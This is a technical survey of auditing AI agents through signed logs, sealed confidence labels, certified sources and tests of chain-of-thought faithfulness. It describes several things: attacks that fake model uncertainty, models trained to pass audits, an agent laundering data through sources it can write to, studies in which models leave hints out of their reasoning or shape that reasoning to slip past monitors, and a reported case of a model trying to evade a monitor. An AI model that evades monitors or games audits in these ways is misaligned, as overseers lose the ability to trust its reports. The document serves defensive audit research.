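Most of the current standards work builds on SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in June 2026, describes how it works. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that the statement was logged. SCITT was designed for supply chains in general, so others have to specify what a statement about an AI agent contains.

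*Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) discusses seven related drafts, all proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards. They differ mainly in what gets signed and who runs the log.

Each record in Toraman's draft covers a single action and is made at the point where software allows, refuses or dispatches it. Auditors must receive the entire chain from its first record, so they can't check just the month in which a fraud took place. Toraman acknowledges that the draft's own software does not yet produce statements that a SCITT service would have to accept, and that nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering one with an outside service.

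Mih also records single actions and requires a record for every ruling, including refusals. A trail of only successful payments can't show that the company's rules ever stopped one. Each record also states whether the checkpoint observed the action or only received a report of it. A reader must treat an unfamiliar entry in that field as no better than a report.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes signing a whole session at once, including its messages, tool calls and reasoning. An investigator would get both the payment and its context. But the company would have to disclose far more, and the early part of a long session would be unprotected until the software signed the session. The draft was last revised in August 2026.

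*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) separates the roles most clearly. The agent's operator signs the records, and an independent custodian runs the log and checks the hash chain before accepting each record. The draft expired in October 2026.

| Design | Who holds the signing key | Where capture happens | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abak | The producer of each record | At the ruling, its delivery, the action and its effect | Correctness, with one outside checking program |
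| Bindschaedler and colleagues | The operator, for publishing roots | Between the agent and its tools | Speed, storage, cost and simulated tampering |
| Gupta | A separate signing service | In a wrapper around each tool | 150 episodes, with inconsistent results |
| Toraman | The issuer of the receipt | Where software rules on or dispatches an action | Correctness of the checking programs |
| Mih | The producer, with co-signers if wanted | At the ruling, with later outcomes as new records | No measurements reported |

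In most of these designs, the company that runs the agent also controls the key, so the signature protects against outsiders and dishonest employees but not against the company itself. Gupta's separate service changes this only if someone outside the company operates it, and in the tests the service ran on the same system as the agent. An auditor gains more from a witness or log outside the company than from another key inside it.

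Publishing a log that only grows creates a privacy problem, because nobody can remove an entry from it. Mih therefore bars users' identities from the records, even as hashes, because anyone could hash likely names and look for a match. For guessable values such as an invoice amount, Toraman recommends a hash that also depends on a secret key, so that outsiders can't check their guesses.

### When the cryptography ages

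A company may need its payment records for ten years, but the signatures on them may not stay secure that long. Suppose that in 2030 someone learns to forge the kind of signature the company used in 2026. A record signed in 2026 then proves little by itself, because a forger could produce one just like it with any date. The company needs to show that its record existed before forgery became possible.

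A timestamping service can provide that proof by signing a hash of the record and its signature, together with the current time. Before the service's method becomes weak, the company obtains a second timestamp, made with a stronger method, that covers the record, the signature and the first timestamp. Each new timestamp shows that everything it covers existed while the older methods were still secure. The IETF standardised this procedure in 2007 as the Evidence Record Syntax.

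Signing the old records again with a stronger key protects them against later edits by outsiders. But a signature made in 2030 shows only what the company was willing to sign in 2030. Without timestamps from before the old key was broken, an auditor can't tell whether the company altered the records before signing them again.

Replacing a weak hash function takes more work. If someone can find a different record with the same hash as the original, a new timestamp on the old hash would cover both records. The company has to hash the complete records again with a stronger function and have the result timestamped while the old function is still secure. A Merkle tree allows a single timestamp to cover a million records, but the company must still have all of those records to hash them again.

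The agent designs only partly address this. Mih's draft keeps signatures separate from the record's identifier, so a company can add a signature without changing the links between records. But the draft allows only one signature method, Ed25519, and bases the identifier on SHA-256, so replacing either would require a new version of the draft. Toraman's format requires starting a new chain when the key changes.

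Under AIREP, once an auditor treats a key as revoked, every record signed with it falls back to Core, including genuine records from years earlier. Abak notes that judging these records by their original date would require independent proof of when they were signed, and leaves that proof outside the three classes.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge signatures made with Ed25519, which Abak, Toraman and Mih use, or with RSA, which Gupta uses. In 2024, NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist such attacks. A company that has to keep its records for years could have the latest state of its trail timestamped now under one of these standards. This would cost little, even if no such computer appears in that time.

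## Putting labels into the audit trail

The company can seal a label in the purchasing agent's record like any other field, with hashes, signatures and a witness. An auditor can then establish that at 14:01 the agent gave the account number a confidence of 60 per cent under version 3 of the company's labelling rule. Sealing stops the company from changing that figure to 20 or 95 per cent once it learns how the payment turned out. It does not make the label true, and the account may still belong to a fraudster.

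### Sealing before anyone knows the outcome

The order of the steps matters:

1. Before the payment goes out, the software records the label, the event it refers to, the inputs behind it and the version of the rule that produced it.
2. The software seals this record while nobody knows whether the payment was right.
3. Once the outcome is clear, the software adds a new record with the outcome, its source and the hash of the label's record.
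4. Anyone who later finds a mistake adds a correction that refers to the old record, which stays in place.

A witness that signs once an hour is good enough for a fraud that surfaces weeks later, but too slow for a transfer that the bank rejects within seconds, because the company could see the rejection and rewrite the label before the next signature.

The rule version matters because the same number can arise in different ways. In Hathidara's experiments, the agent wrote its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the software entered 0.5 if the number was missing or malformed. A stored 0.5 could mean the agent reported 50 or gave no usable number. An auditor can tell these apart only if the record also includes the agent's original text.

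An auditor who has the inputs and the rule can recompute the label. For the three claims on the invoice, the weakest-link rule gave 0.60 and the average gave 0.85. If the company's stated rule is the weakest link and the sealed label is 0.85, something went wrong before the label was sealed. This check works only for fixed rules. A language model may give a different number when asked again, so the auditor has to take the model's original answer from the record and can recompute only what the software did with it.

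The sealed record should include the action as well as the label. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received material that looked relevant to questions nobody could answer. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48, so an auditor who looked only at the probabilities would have missed almost the whole effect.

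### Scoring the labels, and what missing records do to the score

In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 payments labelled 90 per cent were right, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the company leaves 20 of the 30 failures out of the trail, every hash and signature will still be valid, but the auditor will see 70 successes among 80 payments, or 87.5 per cent, and the gap will shrink to 2.5 points.

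Sealing each label before the outcome makes this harder, because the company doesn't yet know which payments to leave out. It could still seal all 100 labels and never add the 20 inconvenient outcomes. An auditor can then report the success rate as a range. With 70 known successes, 10 known failures and 20 missing outcomes, the rate lies between 70 and 90 per cent. To find payments that never got a label, the auditor can compare the trail with the bank's list of transfers.

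The choice of cases can bias a score even when nobody cheats. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* reports that an audit covering only answerable questions gives a higher rating to the agent with misleading material because that agent answers more often, even though its decisions were worse than if it had stayed silent.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) applies the same order of steps to a public contest for forecasting agents. Each agent publishes a hash of its forecasts on a blockchain before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards. A program checks them against the hash, then computes the Brier score once an independent service reports what happened. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.02 advantage over the market's score requires about 350 forecasts, and that a 0.01 advantage requires about four times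 as many. At five invoices a day, a company would need 70 working days to collect 350 labels with outcomes.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also state that nobody can report such a track record selectively, which is true of a single agent's history. But any blockchain address can take part, so a developer could enter twenty agents and advertise only the luckiest.

### Hiding a confidence with a random value

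The forecasters publish hashes so that rivals can't copy their forecasts before the deadline. A company has a different reason to keep confidence labels private, since a fraudster who could see them might adjust a forged invoice until the agent's confidence rose.

An ordinary hash would not hide the label, because anyone could try all 101 values from 0 to 100. The software therefore has to add a random value *s*, called a salt, and publish

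*H*(*s* ‖ confidence).

To open the label later, the company reveals both the confidence and *s*, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The company can't open it as a different number, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an IETF standard for hidden fields, requires each salt to be unpredictable, contain at least 128 random bits, and be used only once, according to OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*. With 128 bits, each confidence value could be paired with any of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts. If the company reused a salt, opening one label would reveal it, and anybody could then guess each of the other labels that share it in at most 101 tries.

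A company that loses a salt can no longer open the label, so a company that regrets a label may pretend to have lost the salt. The auditor should treat an unopened label like a missing outcome and count it both ways.

### A provider that feigns uncertainty

A sealed label can still be dishonest. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender lowers its model's confidence for that group, and the software labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them to a slow review. A company could delay an unwelcome supplier's invoices in the same way.

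Their attack, Mirage, retrains the model on the chosen group. If there are *C* possible answers, the training pushes the model towards a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/*C*

for the correct answer and (1 − ε)/*C* for each of the others. With two answers and ε = 0.2, these are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still picks the correct answer, but a lender that requires 70 per cent confidence will turn the case over to review. An audit of accuracy finds nothing. Proof that the lender ran its model correctly doesn't help either, because the altered model really does produce 60 per cent.

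Calibration gives the lender away, since the model is right far more often in this group than its confidence implies. The lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, however. Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The lender commits to its model, much as a salted hash commits a company to a label.
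2. For every case in a reference set with known answers, the lender proves which probabilities the committed model gives.
3. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence and, without revealing the values, adds up the cases, the confidences and the correct answers in each bin.
4. For each bin *b* with *n*_b cases, it checks that |correct answers − sum of confidences| ≤ α*n*_b, where α is a public tolerance. The auditor learns only whether all bins passed.

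Further proofs can show an applicant that a particular confidence came from the audited model.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the attack on one synthetic dataset and the four below. The calibration columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) over all cases and the error in the bin where the attack puts its targets.

| Dataset and targeted group | Accuracy before / after | ECE before / after | Error in targeted bin | Proof time per case |
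|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 91.7% / 91.8% | 0.009 / 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
| Adult (income): married people in professional jobs | 85.0% / 84.9% | 0.011 / 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |
| UTKFace (age from a photo): white men | 56.9% / 57.0% | 0.067 / 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |
| CIFAR-100 (objects in images): willows | 84.0% / 83.9% | 0.066 / 0.182 | 0.585 | Under 333 s |

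Auditors need to check each bin as well as the average error. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might accept an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 as ordinary imperfection. With a tolerance of 0.03, both the Credit and the Adult model would pass on the average because the targeted groups are small, even though the errors in the targeted bins are three to four times the tolerance. Models that have not been manipulated can also fail, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

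The time and data needed for a proof depend on the size of the model. At the rates in the table, a laptop would need about an hour for the 9,000 reference cases in Credit and would exchange about 25 gigabytes of data with the auditor. For the 4,741 faces, it would need 18 days and exchange 6 terabytes, although the figures for images are partly estimates. These models all classify one input at a time, and a proof covering a language model's whole run would presumably take far more time and data.

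The proof also depends on the reference data. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from the reference set, the attack became steadily harder to detect. Once the group was gone, only slight underconfidence remained. An auditor who supplies the data therefore has to guess which groups a dishonest lender might target. If the lender supplies the data, the auditor has to trust the lender not to leave those groups out.

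### When the provider has seen the test

Even a representative reference set can mislead if the provider knew it in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examine cryptographic certificates for accuracy, fairness and privacy. Two of the researchers also worked on Confidential Guardian.

In their main example, an insurer wants to deny claims and still pass an accuracy audit. It puts every audit case into its training data with the correct answer, then adds slightly altered copies of each case marked "deny". A decision tree trained on these data answers the audit cases correctly and denies nearly everything else. The cryptography works as intended, because the insurer did train the model this way and the model does give those answers. In one experiment, a model with over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data had less than 30 per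 cent accuracy on new data from the same distribution.

Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the trick, because the insurer can add more copies of the audit cases until the two sets look alike. Luck and colleagues prove that this defeats a standard test for differences between averages.

Two assumptions fail here: that the provider fixes its model before learning the audit data, and that it hasn't manipulated its training data. The second matters for certificates about the training itself. For example, a certificate of privacy-preserving training assumes that each person appears once in the data, but the provider can weaken the protection by copying someone's record many times. Luck and colleagues found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable, three of them because they allow audits on public datasets.

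None of the nine certifies calibration, so we can only infer whether the attack would work against Confidential Guardian. Confidential Guardian's basic version uses a public reference set, and the lender doesn't have to commit to a model before seeing that set. A lender could try to train a model that gives suitable confidence scores for the published cases but artificially low ones for similar people elsewhere. Nobody has reported testing this. It may only partly work, since Luck and colleagues got weaker results with neural networks than with decision trees. On employment data, their networks averaged 89 per cent accuracy on the audit cases and 70 per cent on new ones.

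The remedy is to change the order. The provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh cases, and only then does the provider prove the result. For accuracy, the chance that the measured error rate on *n* cases is off by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, that is less than one in a thousand. A model that passes can still have a true error rate up to 2δ, or four percentage points, above the limit. That margin would be far too coarse for the 4,800-euro invoices, where the company can tolerate only one wrong payment in 240. By the same formula, narrowing the margin to 0.4 points would take a million cases. The auditor also can't reuse cases that a provider has seen.

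Labels sealed on real payments avoid part of this problem. Nobody knows a payment's outcome when the software seals its label, so the company can't train its agent to match that outcome. But the auditor has to wait for the outcomes too, and so learns about a bad model only after it has made real decisions.

### Certified sources

Provenance labels need a different kind of support, because a seal on the entry "company database" doesn't show that the database ever gave the answer. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expired in September 2026, proposes that sources sign their own answers. The signatures are meant to prevent semantic laundering, in which a weak claim gains standing by passing through a trusted tool.

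The scheme is modeled on website certificates, which identify a site's owner without judging its pages. A root authority certifies authorities for particular fields, such as medicine or law. Those authorities audit individual sources and certify them, normally for no more than a year. When an agent sends a query, the source signs a single package containing the query, the response, the time, the agent's identity and a random number that the agent chose. This prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as new, or an answer to one question as the answer to another.

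Bondar defines four levels. Level 0 has no provenance, level 1 logs where answers came from, and level 2 requires signed answers from certified sources. At level 3, every query must also pass through a checkpoint that rejects uncertified answers and keeps a hash-chained log. A purchasing agent at level 3 could read an e-mailed invoice only if the mail server were a certified source, and the server's signature would prove only that the message had arrived.

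An agent that can write to the sources it consults creates a loophole. If it copies the fraudster's account number into the supplier database and queries the database the next day, the number comes back with a valid signature. Bondar used a program that explores every possible sequence of steps in a model of the system, and it found this loophole after three steps. When agents couldn't write to the sources they consult, the program didn't find the loophole in any of 286 states. Bondar also proposes giving no credit to anything the same agent wrote, or requiring an outside review before a new entry counts.

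### Attested facts and a fixed policy

An agent that receives a signed answer still decides what to do with it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes that decision away from the agent for selected actions. The approach is inspired by how institutions treat doctors. A pharmacy requires a valid licence and prescription but doesn't examine the doctor's reasoning.

The agent first declares its intended action, and a central hub returns a random identifier and a list of required facts. The agent then collects a signed statement of each fact from a separate outside body. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy, refusing the action by default. In one example, the hub releases new software only if the tests passed, two people approved the code and a scan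 found no serious security flaws. A third party can later take the statements from the log and apply the policy again.

For the invoice, the policy might require the supplier's bank to confirm who owns the account. That would stop the fraud even if nobody recognised the forgery. The bank's statement would need to include the account number. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the signed test result doesn't include the version tested, so its meaning depends on how the testing service connects the identifier to a version.

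| | Certificate authorities | Institutional attestation |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders sign | Each answer from a certified source | Each fact required for one declared action |
| Who decides on the action | The agent | A fixed policy |
| Whom the auditor has to trust | The authorities that vetted the source, the source itself to be accurate, and the operator to let no query bypass the checkpoint | Each outside body to be truthful and guard its key, the authors of the policy, and whoever chose which actions it covers |

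Both designs spread trust among more parties, but neither can detect when a certified body signs a false statement. Bondar explicitly leaves inaccurate sources and collusion between a source and its authority out of scope. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that a fact can change between the signature and the action, and that an agent might reach a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps.

There is little evidence yet on how either would work in practice. Bondar expects the added delay to be negligible compared with network delay, and Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept without performance measurements. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that collecting several statements may be too burdensome for routine actions. For example, a company might reasonably ask for the bank's confirmation before paying a new account, but not before paying a 50-euro invoice to a familiar one.

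## Whether the stated sources and reasons shaped the decision

Suppose the payment record contains a signed statement from the supplier's bank, which the agent cites as its reason for paying. An auditor can check the signature and confirm that the statement names the supplier as the account's owner, but neither check shows whether the agent would have paid without the statement.

The bank's statement supports the agent's claim, but the agent relied on it only if it influenced what the agent wrote or did. An agent can decide based on the e-mail and cite the bank's statement afterward. It can also leave out something that influenced it, such as a line in the e-mail threatening to stop deliveries. A company that wants to prevent the next bad payment needs to know what the agent relied on, because improving a source the agent ignores won't change its decisions.

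### Citations added after the fact

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model had retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any retrieved page that supports the statement. This citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as if the model had used the page.

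They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations, on questions that Wikipedia can answer:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one of them for a short statement, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers pasted those bare words at the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.

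The words "Emperor penguin" alone don't establish which penguin is the biggest, so if the model cites the altered document for them, it is probably just matching words.

| Document that received the words | How often the model cited it for them |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

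The 12 per cent is 116 of the 936 cases in which the model repeated its earlier statement. Wallat and colleagues summarise the results as showing that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, and others repeat the figure in that form. The experiment measured only how often one model cited a doctored document. The model may have used the original passage and then cited the wrong one, so the result doesn't show that it answered from memory. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require looking at the model's internal states. The figure also doesn't show how often current models cite doctored documents.

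Another way to test whether an answer relies on a source is to change the source's content and see whether the answer changes to match. Ozturk and Aydiner, whose six labels were described earlier, tried this on five cases in September 2026, and the answer followed the altered source in all five. They call the result partial because they did not complete the full test protocol, and the sample is also very small. A system that follows its sources only 55 per cent of the time would still pass all five cases about one time in twenty.

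### Removing one document at a time

If an answer changes when a document disappears, the document probably mattered. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, turn this idea into a score. Their system retrieves ten documents and writes an answer, then removes each document in turn and writes the answer again. To compare two sets *X* and *Y*, it computes the share of their members that they do not have in common:

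Δ(*X*, *Y*) = 1 − |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|.

The influence of document *i* is then

φᵢ = 0.8 × Δ(words before, words after) + 0.2 × Δ(citations before, citations after).

A document counts as influential if its score reaches a threshold, normally the median of the ten scores. Combining whether a document was influential with whether it was cited gives four verdicts.

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
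|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. It answered 53.53 per cent correctly and scored 71.55 per cent for citation fidelity, which is how well the titles the model cited match the titles the benchmark lists as necessary. So it often cited the right pages and still gave the wrong answer. Citation fidelity doesn't measure whether the model relied on the sources it cited, or whether a particular passage supports a particular sentence.

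The full run did not measure influence, because eleven answers per question would have cost about ten times as much. The evidence on influence comes from a single question, whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right pages. The influence test labelled one of these pages "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation", and it labelled seven of the eight uncited documents influential.

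The scoring explains much of this seemingly alarming result. A median threshold marks at least half of the documents as influential, however small their effects are. In this example, the ten scores averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest can't have been far below 0.7. Removing any document, including the supposedly hallucinated one, changed most of the wording. The score therefore seems to pick up rephrasing as much as influence. For a purchasing agent, a better test would be whether the agent still pays, how much, and to which account.

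Removing one document at a time also underestimates the influence of duplicated information. If the e-mail and a summary of it both contain the account number, the agent can lose either one and still pay the same account. Both would appear to have little influence, although the agent got the number from them. An auditor would have to remove all the copies together, and could use the provenance chains described earlier to find them.

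### Whether the reasoning mentions a hint

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text were complete, an auditor could simply read why the agent paid. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses the requirement as a path, under which whatever in the prompt affects the answer has to pass through the written reasoning on the way. Researchers look for shortcuts around that path with a test that Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied to twelve models:

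1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is

cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.

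The early results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that planted hints changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot by task. Neither group tested models trained to reason at length. Chen and colleagues did in 2025 and, as Young reports, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

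In the cases Young analysed, open-weight models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Model size made little difference to disclosure, but the kind of hint mattered more. The models disclosed the hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it was an answer key supposedly obtained without permission, but only 35.5 per cent of the time when it was a statement that the model itself had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation.

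These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Results also vary with the judge. One automated judge found disclosure in 68.3 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's outputs, and another found it in 98.9 per cent of the same outputs. A supplier that advertises a disclosure rate should therefore publish the hints and the judge it used.

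A rough keyword search also found that the models mentioned hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their answers to the user. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same questions and models, reports that the two texts diverge in 55.4 per cent of cases. A company that stores only the explanation its agent gives the clerk would lose most of these mentions. But some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so their customers can't store the full text.

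### Influences that nobody points out

An exam hint that names the answer is hard to overlook. In an accounts department, the influence is more likely to be a passing remark, such as a mention that the supplier is a small family firm. Duzan and Stickland (2026) compared the two situations in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave seven models the same irrelevant detail, either as a casual aside or with an instruction to act on it and hide that they had done so. A monitor, another language model told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the model. The table shows how often the monitor was right when the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

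| Task | Casual aside | Instruction to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as which flight to book | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Very hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 60% |
| Choosing a programming library | 93% | 94% |

When someone told the models to hide something, they revealed this by writing about the instruction. A detail that nobody drew attention to often changed their choice without appearing in their reasoning.

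When Duzan and Stickland told the models to base their everyday choices on practical factors such as price and timing, the detail still changed the choices almost as often as before, but detection fell from 16 to 5 per cent. A company that takes the similar precaution of telling its agent to consider only the facts of the invoice may likewise find that other details show up less in the agent's reasoning but still affect its decisions.

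Detection improved when the models needed written reasoning to use the detail. The researchers replaced the direct statement that an airline's parent company had withheld wages with a chain of statements that the model had to connect. On the everyday choices they could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent. More capable models needed longer chains: six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed fifteen. If later models can connect even more statements without writing anything down, fewer influences will have to appear in the text.

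OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. The main cause is that Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often writes none or almost none. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the grounds given in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers to these questions, however, mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

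Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at shaping its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words or writing about something unrelated. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests don't show that Astra does this unprompted, but OpenAI saw some cases in which it tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew the monitor was there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways of auditing alignment that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

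### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Written reasoning still helps monitors. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text. If a plan is too complicated for a model to carry out without writing it down, a monitor has a good chance of seeing it.

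Explanations also help predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour on similar questions, with and without its explanation. For the best models, the explanation corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations raised overall prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The opposing position is that the text is not a record of the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which it can fail to be one, each of which calls for its own test:

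| What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and writes a justification afterwards | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
| The model needs the room to compute, but the words don't reflect what it computes | Remove or alter parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers |
| The exact wording carries a hidden message | Paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops |

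*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied the second kind of test to 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74 to 88 per cent of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. The general-purpose models mostly produced what the paper calls decorative reasoning, meaning that removing it didn't change their answers. So an auditor can't assume that a model's written reasoning affected its answer.

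Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a full set of such tests. They still consider the reasoning worth monitoring, and want developers to publish comparable figures so that outsiders can see whether the reasoning is getting less informative.

The two positions are compatible, because what the reasoning contains is better evidence than what it leaves out. Suppose a remark in the e-mail influences half of an agent's payments, and a monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 16 per cent of the influenced payments, as with the everyday choices, then the chance that the remark influenced a payment with clean reasoning is

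(0.5 × 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

The clean reasoning lowers the auditor's suspicion only from 50 to 46 per cent. If the monitor catches 93 per cent, as with the programming libraries, suspicion falls to about 7 per cent. In either case, an auditor who reads "the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, so I will skip the check" has learned something important.

### Comparing the reasons with internal activity

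Researchers can also check a stated reason against the model's activations. If they find activations that correspond to the reason, and changing those activations changes the decision, that is some evidence that the reason influenced the decision.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried this with DeepSeek-14B, an open model, as it looked for security flaws in code. They first trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether its reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a flaw. These classifiers worked well, but a classifier given only the text did about as well. The activations were recorded while the model reread its own reasoning, so they may have reflected only the text.

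They then found the direction in the activations that corresponded to identifying a flaw and held it at its average value while the model worked. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they did the same to random directions. The stated step therefore seems to have some connection with the verdict, but the difference is small and of borderline statistical significance.

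In a second study, a hint about what an authority believed changed a model's answers. Seven analyses failed to find a compact mechanism that carried the effect. Li and colleagues point out that a mechanism may still exist, spread over many parts of the network.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does because the code contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

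The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They tested three tools that had each helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted quirks, but none improved the predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but their output almost never included a statement that one caused the other. The tool that describes activations in plain language produced an explicit causal statement for 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked. If an auditor used such a tool on the purchasing agent, it might report that the model was "thinking about" the bank's statement and about paying, which the auditor could have guessed from the log.

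These results cover a few open models, and better tools may improve on them. A company that rents a closed model can't use these tools or the confidence methods that read activations. Editing the parameter names, by contrast, required only rerunning the model.

### Rerunning the decision

Replay means giving the agent the recorded inputs again and checking whether it makes the same decision. The auditor has to supply the stored answers from the database and the other tools, since the live answers may have changed. The auditor also has to stop the run before the agent makes the payment, as with the repeated runs used for confidence labels.

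A language model can give different outputs for the same input because it normally picks each token partly at random. An operator can set the model's "temperature" to zero so that it always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. Ozturk and Aydiner report that in 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a single prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

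This happens because servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers, and rounding makes the order matter. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then be different too.

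Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that the order of the calculations no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 outputs were then identical. A company that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model depends on its provider to make this change and to keep the old version of the model available.

Without such control, a replay with a different outcome doesn't show that anyone falsified the record. An auditor can rerun the decision many times and count how often the agent makes the recorded choice. If the agent pays the invoice in 29 of 30 reruns, the recorded payment was typical of it. If it never pays, something may be missing from the recorded inputs, but the result could also be chance. An agent that pays one time in ten would never pay in 30 reruns about 4 per cent of the time.

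Counting also lets an auditor test whether a reason, such as the second model's approval, led to the payment, which the record alone can't show. The auditor can change the second model's "yes" to "no" and run the agent another 30 times. If the number of payments falls from 29 to 2, the approval normally decides whether the agent pays. If it falls only to 28, the approval has little effect, whatever the agent wrote about it. Karvonen and colleagues ran whole investigations of this kind, with 5 to 15 edits each, for one or two dollars.

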